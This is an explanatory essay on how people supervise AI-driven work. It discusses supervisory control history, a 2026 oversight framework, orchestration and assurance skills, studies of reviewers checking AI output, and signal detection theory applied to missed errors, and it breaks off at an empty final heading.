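# Skills for governing AI-driven work: checking outputs, detecting implausible results and escalating errors

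## From doing the work to supervising it

In an AI-driven process, an AI system produces most of the intermediate or final results, but people still set the task, review the results and are responsible for them. People use such processes to draft accounts, write software, summarise news articles and flag suspect regions on medical scans. In many of them the AI system is an agent, which plans and carries out several steps by itself using tools such as files, code or email. The professionals who used to do this work must now judge whether a result they did not produce is right, and act when it is wrong.

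In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company receives 1,000 supplier invoices a week. An AI process reads them, enters the figures in a table and drafts a cost report from it. One employee reviews the report. The process has an error rate of 2%, meaning that 2% of its outputs are wrong before anyone reviews them. At one reading per invoice, that makes 20 wrong entries and 980 correct ones each week. The employee knows roughly how many errors to expect but not which entries are wrong.

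Some of the 20 will be easy to spot, such as an empty field or a date in the next century. The troublesome ones are silent errors, which leave the output looking finished and pass the checks already in place. If the system reads $1,480 as $14,800, the report still adds up, because the system computes the total from the misread figure. Silent errors also occur in prose, where the grammar and layout may show no sign of a mistake. In September 2023 VG, Norway's largest paper, ran an AI-written summary reporting that someone had shot the footballer Erling Haaland. A photographer had actually taken pictures of him posing as a Viking, and the AI system got one word wrong, according to a November 2026 essay in Social Europe.

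Reviewers let errors of this kind through partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence or without looking for other evidence. Examples include an employee who sees tidy columns and signs the report without opening an invoice, and one who remembers a supplier's bill as much smaller but lets the figure stand. An employee who suspects an error and cannot settle the matter alone can instead escalate it, which means passing it to someone with the authority or expertise to act on it, such as the finance manager who can hold back the report or the technician who can find out why the system misreads one supplier's layout.

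### Supervisors of machines

Engineers worked on this arrangement decades before language models. In early undersea systems, operators directed vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance while the machinery handled part of the task by itself. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed such systems and treated the operator's role as supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council edited by Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), defines the term as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically.

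The name comes from a comparison with managing people that Ferrell and Sheridan drew in 1967. A supervisor gives general directives, and staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. A computer can take the staff's role. But the supervisor of a complex, partly independent system cannot follow everything that happens in it and depends on what the computer reports.

Sheridan and Hennessy divided the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience to plan better. In the invoice process, the employee decides what the cost report must cover, tells the system how to sort costs, watches the results, corrects or stops a bad run, and changes the instructions for the following week. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984)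 lists discovering that the computer has failed as a separate function from monitoring. The separation is useful because a person can monitor a process and still miss a failure.

The workshop report also anticipates later work on automation bias. An operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. An operator with too little trust wastes time checking low-level functions that work. Operators can also trust a system too much. The report cites a 1982 finding by Wood that relatively inexperienced operators may hand a task to a computer even when readily available evidence shows that they could do it better and faster themselves.

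### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic criticism of leaving people to supervise automation. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants that run a continuous process, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as possible and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, whether or not people do them well. Operators must then check that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, either take over or call someone more experienced.

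Taking over is hard because it requires a current picture of the process, which takes time to form. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what was going on. Someone who has only been watching and must act quickly has minimal information, and their skills may have faded from disuse. Even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Bainbridge was also skeptical of making operators keep a written log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

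Bainbridge's deepest objection is that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." A company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet the company asks the operator to confirm that the computer is doing the job well. If designers can specify the decisions fully, the computer makes them faster and weighs more variables than any person can follow, so nobody can check them in real time. The operator can judge only whether the decisions look broadly acceptable. And if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear how the operator should judge its decisions.

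How much of this applies to office work depends on the task. Bainbridge's operators often had only minutes or seconds, and she granted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The employee with the cost report has more time and can open the original invoice, where a misread amount is easy to see. Checking a single invoice is therefore quite possible, but checking 1,000 a week, nearly all of them correct, is much harder. The task approaches Bainbridge's impossible case when the AI system does something the reviewer could not have done, such as a statistical analysis by an unfamiliar method.

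Her remedies are still useful. She wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is out of control. An error in a report can go unnoticed in a similar way. When a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should make them using methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. She also suspected that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

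### Zuboff's mills and banks

For *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), Shoshana Zuboff did fieldwork in workplaces that had recently moved onto computers, including three paper mills, a bank and an insurance company, according to a Christian Science Monitor review, *Computer transformations in the world of workers*. Workers in a mill had known the state of the pulp by feeling and smelling it. After computerisation, they sat at screens and had to infer it from patterns in the data. Zuboff called the old knowledge action-centred skill and said the new work required intellective skill. Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, a close reading of the book, explains that she took intellective skill to consist of abstraction, explicit inference and procedural reasoning.

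Many factory workers found the change disorienting. Some did not believe the numbers on the screen, while others came to rely on the computer completely. There was similar trouble in banking, where one professional told Zuboff that with the manual systems "we had a smell for errors", but that nobody could sniff the new technology.

Zuboff also saw a benefit in information technology. She argued that it can "informate" work as well as automate it, meaning that a computer records what a process does and so makes it visible. Workers can learn from this record, sometimes more than their managers know. But managers tended to favour automation, partly because spreading knowledge more widely threatened their authority. Managers face the same choice with the invoice process. It can keep every reading and correction, but the employee can learn from that record only if managers give her access to it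 and time to study it.

### The 2026 oversight framework

Sheridan, Bainbridge and Zuboff wrote about particular kinds of plant and office. In March 2026, twenty researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy, law and neighbouring fields gave a general account of overseeing AI systems in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). The paper is partly a response to the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 14 requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems but does not settle what they should do day to day.

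They define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It consists of monitoring and intervention. In monitoring, people compare the system's operation and output with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. In intervention, people act on what they find by correcting an output, halting the process, escalating a decision or having the system redesigned. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign the role and train someone for it, rather than rely on a colleague who happens to glance at the report.

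Each part has preconditions, three for monitoring and two for intervention. The right-hand column below applies them to the invoices.

| Precondition | What it asks | In the invoice process |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | Do the overseers have the right information, in time? | Can the employee open the original invoice, or does she see only the finished report? |
| Information detection | Can they notice the relevant cues? | Does an unusual amount stand out among 1,000 rows? |
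| Information interpretation | Do they read the cues correctly? | Does she take a tenfold jump for a misreading or for a large order? |
| Oversight capability | Are they able to act? | May she hold back the report, and is she willing to? |
| Intervention feasibility | Is there an action that works in the circumstances? | Can anyone correct the table before the report is due? |

A process can meet four of these and still let the error through. The last two are the easiest to neglect, because they depend more on permissions, deadlines and courage than on skill in checking. Gaube and colleagues include authority, expertise and willingness to act in an overseer's capability, and they warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

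They also divide oversight into at least three layers, illustrated with an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist sees that the tool has misread a scan and changes that patient's report. Systemic oversight deals with patterns across many cases. For example, a clinical safety officer tracks the tool's performance over time, and developers retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts, and a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to demand retraining. One person can have roles in more than one layer, and escalation connects the layers. A radiologist who overrides the tool's result can also report the pattern upwards, and the clinical lead can then suspend the tool for the affected conditions and notify the vendor.

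The invoice process as described has only the first layer, real-time oversight. If the employee corrects the same supplier's misread total every Monday, she is doing that oversight competently, but the error will keep recurring because nobody is responsible for finding the cause.

The framework also sets out three levels of ambition for oversight. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person finds inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the most demanding level, the person rejects the wrong outputs and keeps the right ones, and the person and system together do better than either would alone.

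The framework is a way of asking questions, and the evidence for it shows that those questions can reveal design flaws. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, two people shared the overseer's role, and writing down their duties revealed the risk that each would leave problems to the other. The exercise did not measure whether organisations that use the template catch more errors. The framework also focuses on real-time oversight, which its designers concede may be infeasible where many agents interact.

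### How far the work has shifted

Examples of the shift are easy to find in 2026. Social Europe describes Norwegian newsrooms where an editor now reads every AI summary before publication, and software teams whose engineers generate code and then focus on verifying and testing it. After introducing a customer-service bot, IKEA retrained its 8,500 call-centre workers, whose work now includes calls the bot could not resolve.

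The shift is harder to measure. The Work AI Institute tried to do so by surveying 6,000 digital workers in the United States, Britain and Australia between December 2025 and January 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) reports that respondents saved about 11 hours a week with AI and spent more than six on "botsitting", which covers checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. Botsitting took 37% of their time with AI, and producing work with it took 36%. Paul Leonardi, one of the researchers, said that companies are "essentially expecting individual contributors to act as managers", which is Sheridan's comparison from the staff's side. The institute's sponsor, Glean, sells workplace AI, and the survey answers are almost a year old.

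Some of the checking shifts to managers. In a 2026 survey of more than 2,000 American workers, reported in Founder Reports' *AI Is Quietly Adding to Your Manager's Workload*, 57% of managers had fixed or redone work from colleagues who relied too heavily on AI, compared with 38% of non-managers.

Other surveys suggest a smaller change. Frequent AI users told Gallup that they spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). In Epoch AI's 2026 survey, *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, AI rarely performed most or all of a task. Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits and heavily reworked or redid only 5%.

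The last two figures may mean that most outputs were good, but they would look the same if people were not checking. An employee who never opened an invoice would report using all of the AI's readings unchanged. There is some reason to worry about this second possibility, since 41% of respondents in the Work AI Institute's survey admitted that they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they could not explain.

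## How orchestration and assurance skills differ from delivery skills

A clerk who types 1,000 invoices a week into a table needs delivery skills, the skills of producing the work itself. When an AI system does the typing, the company depends more on orchestration and assurance skills. Orchestration means dividing work among AI systems and people, specifying it, and deciding where someone must check it. Assurance means gathering evidence that a result is right and judging whether that evidence is enough. One person often needs all three kinds of skill, but each starts from different material and leads to a different product.

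| Skill | Starts from | Decides | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | One supplier's invoice | What the amount is and which cost category it belongs in | A row in the table |
| Orchestration | The finance manager's request for a weekly cost report | Which steps the AI system does, what counts as a correct row, where the process pauses for a check | Instructions, acceptance criteria and checkpoints |
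| Assurance | The finished table and report, and the original invoices | Which evidence to look at and whether it is enough | A signature, a rejection or an escalation |

Someone can be good at one of these skills and poor at another. An employee with weak orchestration skills might forget to specify that refunds count as negative amounts, so the system follows its instructions and adds every refund to the total. An employee with weak assurance skills might then check the total by adding up the same column, get the same wrong figure and accept it.

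*From Learning-by-Doing to Doing-Without-Learning* (Varone, Bolici and Crowston, 2026) arranges these activities in a cycle of four successive phases: framing the problem, prompting the system, interpreting its output and verifying it. Framing and prompting belong to orchestration, and the other two mostly to assurance. The paper cites several earlier studies in which knowledge of the field predicted performance but prompting skill did not. Experienced people wrote shorter prompts because they could already judge and adapt the answer, while novices wrote long ones and got no better results. The paper is mainly theoretical, but it also draws on 16 interviews with university staff and students who write research software. One of them looks into AI-written code only when the results "don't pass a sniff test".

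### Setting up the work

The invoice process has at least four steps: reading the amounts, assigning cost categories, adding up and writing the commentary. If one agent does all of them in a single run, the employee sees only the end product. If it stops after the table, she can compare the rows with the invoices before the agent writes commentary based on them. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use a coding agent on a data-science task. One, a software engineer, gave the agent one step at a time. She said that when it wrote a lot of code at once, she struggled to understand the code, let alone fix its mistakes.

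Acceptance criteria state what a result must satisfy before anyone uses it. For the invoices, they might require that every amount match the original document and that each supplier's total agree with that supplier's statement. The $1,480 bill that the system read as $14,800 fails both. It is better to write the criteria before the work starts, because a finished report influences the reader's idea of what a good one looks like. A data scientist in the same study worried that people who start with the AI keep relying on it and become more involved in what it has produced than in their own original idea.

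Criteria can also cover the wrong thing. A designer in the study pasted the list of required outputs into a prompt and asked the agent whether its prototype included them all. The prototype did, and the finished work scored 100% for completeness. But a flaw in the work made the model's accuracy figure meaningless, and checking the list would not have revealed it.

What to delegate depends on how much effort it takes to check the output, as well as on how well the system performs. Reading an amount from an invoice is a good task to delegate because a person can check it in seconds. Deciding whether a payment for a new roof is a repair or an investment is less suitable, because checking the answer means redoing most of the reasoning.

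Checkpoints belong where an error is costly or hard to reverse. Suppose the table also triggers payments. Correcting the row before the payment run takes a minute, but afterwards the company has to recover $13,320 from a supplier. A checkpoint also needs time set aside for it. Ma and colleagues observed a senior data scientist who handed the task to three subordinate agents. The agents took longer than he expected, and the session ended before he could review their work. His years of experience in data science did not help him there because the plan left no time for review.

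### Deciding whether to sign

Assurance starts with choosing evidence. The most useful evidence comes from an independent check, which draws on sources outside the system being checked. Opening the original invoice is an independent check, unlike adding up the table again or asking the system whether it is sure.

The employee must then judge whether she has enough evidence, and intuition is a poor guide. Suppose she opens 50 of the 1,000 invoices at random and every one matches its row. If the table had 20 wrong entries, a sample of that size would miss all of them about 35% of the time. Her clean sample is decent evidence that the system has not misread a tenth of the invoices, but very weak evidence that the table has no errors. Whether it is enough depends on how the finance manager will use the report.

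She then signs, rejects or escalates the result. If it does not satisfy her, rejecting makes sense when she knows what is wrong and the process can redo the work. Otherwise she escalates.

A reviewer who signs off a result should also state how certain it is, which matters far more for a forecast than for a table of past invoices. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes research on two American planning organisations that used the same AI simulation to look 20 years ahead. Planners at one presented detailed 3D forecasts as what would happen, and their audiences stopped seeing a need for planners. Planners at the other limited the detail and put their own judgement ahead of the model, and they kept their role as interpreters. The researchers studied the planners' authority and did not test whose forecasts were better,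 but a reviewer who signs a forecast without stating its uncertainty also makes it look more certain than it is.

### Can someone assure work they could not do?

Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent 30 years studying the search for gravitational waves, never took physics beyond A-level, the English school-leaving exam. According to Physics World, he noticed over lunch with some of the physicists that he was conversing with them seamlessly. This led him to distinguish contributory expertise, which active practitioners of a field have, from interactional expertise, the ability to speak knowledgeably about a field without being able to practise it.

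Collins and Evans, in *Expertise revisited I* (2016), argue that people can gain a practical understanding of a field through talk alone. They think managers of technical projects, peer reviewers and sports coaches who do not play all rely on this kind of understanding. Their best example is an argument between Collins and Barry Barish, then director of the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO. Barish believed the full-size detector would reach its target because a 40-metre prototype had already brought the noise low enough, and the extra length would provide the remaining improvement. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique the full-size detector needed to get enough light. It had not. Barish agreed that the new configuration could add noise of its own, although he thought this was a problem hard work could solve rather than a fundamental obstacle. Collins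 could never have done the work himself, but he found an untested assumption in it, which is a large part of a reviewer's job.

Collins once passed a test in which judges tried to tell his answers from a physicist's, but only after nearly a decade of immersion and with mathematical questions excluded. When he tried to work out some principles of data analysis himself, he ended up in a heated disagreement with the physicists, and the paper calls the attempt futile. Collins and Evans also warn that a clear explanation of science makes people feel they understand it when they do not. AI systems supply clear explanations on demand, so a reviewer can easily acquire that feeling. Goddiksen, in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, finds the distinction fruitful but criticises Collins and Evans for defining it inconsistently and vaguely, which makes it hard to say how much fluency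 a given review requires.

*The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) uses the term "orchestration expertise" for the ability to guide, assess and answer for work that one has delegated and may be unable to do. This covers much of what the definitions above divide into orchestration and assurance. The paper's main example is Maya, an accountant at a restaurant chain whose managers gave her three months to build a live revenue dashboard in Power BI, a data visualisation program she had never used. She had ChatGPT write the code. Her first attempts failed, but she learned to ask for the steps as well as the finished product, and she checked the results against her own Excel reports and the company's accounting system. She noticed when the dashboard showed a whole fiscal year instead of the particular days she had asked for.

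Maya's case shows that people can check the output of code they could not have written. She lacked one delivery skill, coding, but she had 15 years of experience in restaurant accounting and correct figures to compare the output with. She would have had no such benchmark for a number that nobody had calculated before, and matching figures today do not prove that the code will handle next year's data. A financial controller in Mexico City also helped her by explaining how to structure the data. This is a single anonymised case from a project that Rousse or Scapini led, and it includes no count of the errors she missed.

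### What the experiments measured

More data support the case against, but they are less decisive than they first appear. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The dataset did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute for this outcome. By default, the agent built the substitute from the same variables it then used to predict it, so the model's accuracy of 90% or more did not show that it could predict who would leave.

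Of the 15 people who produced a trained model, 11 had this flaw in their model and did not notice it. These 11 included seven of the nine self-rated novices in data science and four of the six self-rated experts. Only two participants showed any awareness of the problem, and both were data scientists.

Experts also scored higher on questions about what they had built, averaging 51% against 22% for novices. Yet three of the eight experts scored zero, and the low scorers had left nearly everything to the agent. With 20 participants from a single company, the comparison suggests at most that delivery skill makes it possible for people to notice this kind of error, provided they stay involved in the work.

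In a larger experiment, reported in *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay participants to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise credits the student's effort on something specific, so a bare "good job" does not count. An AI system gave advice that was right in 16 of every 20 cases.

Averaged over the four versions of the task with AI advice, the tutors flagged about 30% of the wrong outputs (their hit rate), and the lay participants flagged 20%. But the tutors also flagged more of the correct outputs as wrong (their false alarm rate), at 18% against 11%. In 20 cases, the typical tutor caught 1.2 of the four errors and rejected 2.9 of the 16 correct answers, while the typical lay participant caught 0.8 and rejected 1.7. The tutors were therefore less accurate overall, at 72% against 76%, and both groups were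 less accurate than the AI system, at 80%.

The tutors were more willing to disagree, but there is little evidence that they were better at judging when to disagree. It is also doubtful that they were experts in the relevant sense, since their average age was 22 and, without AI advice, they did no better than the lay participants.

In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 undergraduates 14 Python problems, each with a suggestion from an AI assistant. Six of the suggestions contained deliberate mistakes. The researchers measured appropriate reliance, or how well students accepted correct suggestions and rejected wrong ones. Students who rated their programming knowledge higher tended to rely on the AI more appropriately (a correlation of 0.37, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one). Self-rated AI literacy was not significantly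 related to appropriate reliance.

This is the clearest support in these studies for the view that knowing the field matters more than knowing AI. However, students with more programming knowledge did better mainly because they rejected fewer good suggestions. Nothing measured beforehand, including programming knowledge, significantly predicted who would accept bad ones. The tutors showed roughly the opposite pattern, rejecting more of everything. With only 50 students, the study could also have missed a modest effect on catching errors.

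Even experts who are good at telling good output from bad miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026), which presents an AI system that evaluates teaching videos, tested experts with seeded errors, which are known errors placed among real outputs to train reviewers or measure their hit rate. The experts caught 44% of them, with a false alarm rate of 10%. Experience may not change how people check. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of researchers who write code, found that confidence in evaluating AI output rose only slightly with years of programming (a correlation of 0.17) and that experienced respondents used much the same checking methods as everyone else.

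One experiment provides contrary evidence. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026) had 85 people play a homeowner who uses ChatGPT to find five ways of cutting the energy bill. They compared participants with more and less knowledge of building energy and of AI on 20 measures. Only one measure differed significantly, and it differed by AI literacy. At the usual significance threshold, chance alone would be expected to produce one such result in 20. The measures described the conversations and the energy analysis, so they are weak evidence of whether people could tell when the advice was wrong.

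### Which parts of assurance need delivery skill

Comparing a result with a trusted record seems to need the least delivery skill. The employee can check an invoice amount without knowing how the system reads documents, and Maya could check her dashboard without knowing Power BI. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes AI-supported tasks that verification routines can make safer from those that require expertise and judgement in the discipline.

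Comparing a claim with the evidence printed beside it takes only a little more skill, but people often fail to do it. After the main task, Ma and colleagues asked their participants to evaluate, without AI, a flawed analysis of whether using a particular tool was associated with changes in how people collaborate. Seventy percent objected that the analysis left out everyone who did not use the tool, a flaw they could find by reading. But nobody noticed that the analysis reported correlations of about −0.005, which is practically zero, alongside text explaining what a negative correlation would mean. Several participants could build such an analysis themselves, so a lack of delivery skill probably does not explain why they missed the error. An explicit instruction to compare every conclusion with its number might have helped more than further expertise.

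Judging a method takes more than careful reading. To see why the employee-turnover model was worthless, a reviewer had to find out how the agent had substituted for the missing data and understand why that made the accuracy figure circular. One designer who kept reading the agent's output told the researchers she did not understand it and could not really pick out issues. Someone with long exposure to such work might learn to ask the right question, as Collins did with Barish, but nobody in the experiment without data-science skills did so.

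Judging whether the evidence is sufficient probably falls in between. It depends on knowing how this kind of work usually goes wrong, for instance that refunds cause more trouble than ordinary bills. People learn this by doing the work, but they can also learn it from colleagues or a record of past errors. None of these experiments tested that judgement separately.

Diagnosing an error usually requires delivery skill, but the reviewer does not need to have that skill. Varone and colleagues describe workers of intermediate skill who can sense that an output is off but cannot say why. These workers can escalate the output even though they would struggle to correct it. A company can therefore use reviewers who could not do the work themselves, but their approval adds very little unless they have a trusted record to compare the output with or a practitioner to ask.

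### How employers and skills frameworks describe the new roles

Job descriptions have begun to use the same vocabulary. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes the software engineer as an orchestrator of AI agents. Rousse and Scapini quote him as insisting that the engineer still needs enough understanding to know "what result is suspicious".

Deloitte's *The work chart vs. org chart* applies the idea to whole companies. Managers would move from collecting status reports to orchestration and coaching, and junior employees from writing first drafts to verification, monitoring and handling exceptions. In its example of a monthly financial close, two types of role replace the accountant, analyst and manager, and a report for company leaders takes 3–4 working days instead of 6–8. Deloitte labels the example illustrative, so the figures are not results from a real company. Deloitte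 also sells advice on this sort of reorganisation. The paper's most useful suggestion is "fused build, separated approve", which means that one person can prepare more of the work with AI, but approval stays a separate and traceable human decision where the law or the risk demands it.

Academic lists of skills put more weight on knowing the subject. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a literature review, identified eight competencies for doing research with AI, and domain expertise and oversight of outputs came up most often. These counts reflect what researchers emphasise, since the review did not test which competencies improve results. Measures of "AI fluency" can leave out subject knowledge entirely. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), for example, concerns how skilled people are at using AI and does not measure what they know about the task. An employer who hires on fluency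 alone learns little about whether a candidate can recognise a wrong answer.

Deloitte's plan to have juniors verify outputs is the hardest part to reconcile with the experiments. A new employee can compare invoices with a table on the first day, but approving the method an agent used to forecast next year's costs is closer to the task on which four of six experts failed. Deloitte partly recognises this. It concedes that juniors may have to be more capable than they are now, and proposes that they start with simple fact-checking and move on to harder judgements over time.

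## Why reviewers miss AI errors

A reviewer can know the field, read carefully and still let errors through. How many she catches depends on how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how suspicious she must be before she flags an output. Psychologists measure these separately using signal detection theory, a framework for studying decisions based on uncertain evidence.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

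Suppose the employee who reviews 1,000 invoice readings a week forms an impression of how suspicious each entry looks. Wrong entries look more suspicious on average, but some look ordinary, and some correct ones look odd because the supplier sent an unusually large bill. The employee flags every entry that looks suspicious enough to pass a threshold, called her criterion. If she lowers it, she catches more errors but also flags more correct entries.

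Her hit rate H and her false alarm rate F therefore rise and fall together when only the criterion moves. Sensitivity, or d', measures how far apart the two groups look to her:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The formula assumes that the suspiciousness of wrong entries and correct entries follows bell curves of the same width. If the employee flags 70% of wrong entries and 5% of correct ones, z(H) is 0.52 and z(F) is −1.64, so d' is about 2.17. A d' of zero would mean that she flags wrong and correct entries equally often, so a flag would be no evidence of an error.

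At the 2% error rate, she catches 14 of the week's 20 wrong entries, misses 6 and flags 49 correct ones, so 22% of her flags are real errors. If the system improves and the error rate drops to 0.2%, with the same hit and false alarm rates, she catches on average 1.4 of the week's two errors and still flags about 50 correct entries. Only about 3% of her flags are then real errors, even though she is as skilled as before.

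In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, trained tutors rejected more of the AI's advice than lay people did, whether the advice was right or wrong. Both groups had a d' of about 0.4, so they were about equally able to tell right advice from wrong. The tutors differed mainly in having a lower criterion, meaning they were more willing to reject advice.

### How suspicious a reviewer should be

The best criterion for flagging an entry depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. The employee should flag an entry when the odds that it is wrong exceed the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a miss. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to model radiologists who must decide whether a patient needs treatment or follow-up.

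Before she looks at an entry, the odds that it is wrong are p/(1 − p), where p is the error rate. Her impression then multiplies those odds by a factor, which is how much more often wrong entries look this suspicious than correct ones do. With bell curves of equal width, the natural logarithm of that factor is d' times the entry's distance from the midpoint between the two groups. Setting the resulting odds equal to the cost ratio, and solving for the distance, gives the best criterion:

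c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of false alarm / cost of miss)] / d'

A criterion of zero lies at the midpoint, and a higher one means the reviewer needs more evidence before flagging an entry. Suppose a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. She should then flag any entry with more than about a 1% chance of being wrong. If 2% of entries are wrong, the average entry exceeds that threshold, so she should flag entries unless they look reassuringly normal. If 0.2% are wrong, she should flag only entries that look distinctly suspicious.

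| Error rate | Best criterion | Best hit rate | False alarm rate | Errors missed per week | False flags per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.33 | 92% | 22% | 1.6 of 20 | 220 |
| 0.2% | 0.74 | 63% | 3% | 0.7 of 2 | 34 |

After the system improves, the reviewer's best hit rate falls from about 92% to 63%, although her ability has not changed. Some inattention is rational, because if she kept flagging entries as readily as before, she would flag more than 220 correct entries a week to catch about half an extra error.

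However, this argument holds only if she knows the error rate. If a system update raised the rate from 0.2% to 2% without her knowing, she would miss about seven errors a week by keeping the higher criterion, compared with fewer than two if she lowered it to suit the new rate. The best criterion also depends on whose costs she counts. Her original rates of 70% and 5% would be the best choice at a 2% error rate if a miss cost about 15 times as much as a false alarm. That ratio may fit her own costs, since false alarms take up her time and test her colleagues' patience, while the company pays for most of the misses. The company might put the ratio at 100.

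### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the first experiment on it, by Wolfe and colleagues, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that research has consistently attributed the change mainly to a shift in how much evidence people need before they report a target, with little loss in their ability to tell targets from other items. They describe a leading theory in which people both demand more evidence and give up searching sooner. An employee who expects a table without errors might both accept an odd amount and spend less time looking for one.

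The effect also appears in real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months, so that only about 1% of the cases had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of the six found each of the other eight.

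The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. Combined with the miss rates, these give a d' of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so a higher criterion may not account for all the extra misses. In the laboratory, the radiologists also knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues could hardly have avoided this, because radiologists in a real clinic would notice if half their patients had cancer.

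When errors are rare, reviewers can share a bias towards missing them, and a vote among those reviewers then does not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them. A majority vote of seven students missed slightly more, because adding voters who are more often wrong than right makes a wrong majority more likely. When 25% of the cells were cancerous, voting reduced misses.

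People's expectations seem to be an important part of why they miss errors. In a second experiment, on a platform where people label medical images, Epping and colleagues mixed images that needed labels with images on which people received feedback. They kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% in the images that needed labels and varied it only in the feedback images. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when 20% were.

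Caruso and colleagues also cite several experiments in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people learned after each case whether they had been right. After a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers, people apparently learn to expect nothing. Those experiments did not test the lopsided feedback that the employee gets. She soon finds out when she has flagged a correct entry, but she may never hear about an error she missed. This probably makes her more reluctant to flag.

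### Other causes of a miss

Rare targets cause misses even when no machine gives advice. Four other causes can add to the problem, and they call for different remedies.

| Cause | In the invoice process | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Low prevalence | The employee expects few errors and demands more evidence before flagging | Hits and false alarms both fall as errors get rarer |
| Automation bias | She accepts $14,800 because the system produced it | She would question the same figure if a colleague had entered it |
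| Complacency | After months of clean reports she opens fewer invoices | Checking declines as the good run gets longer |
| Fluency | A polished commentary seems more likely to be true | The same error passes more often in polished form than in clumsy form |
| Declining vigilance | Her attention drifts late in a long session | Misses rise with time on the task even if the error rate is constant |

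Vigilance is probably less important for checking invoices than for live monitoring. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out, vigilance experiments use signals that appear briefly and vanish, whereas a screening image stays until the expert moves on. An invoice also stays on the screen, but an employee watching an agent send payments in real time is more like the participants in those experiments and the operators Bainbridge wrote about.

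Fluent writing could plausibly make reviewers miss errors, especially in AI-written reports, but the experiments below barely test this. Participants mostly saw only a number, a mark or a label, so persuasive prose cannot explain why they accepted errors.

A reviewer may find it hard to tell whether fatigue or automation bias is making her miss errors. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises trainees to notice when they are reading faster, because automation bias, unlike fatigue, is not something they will feel.

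### The same error from a colleague and from an AI

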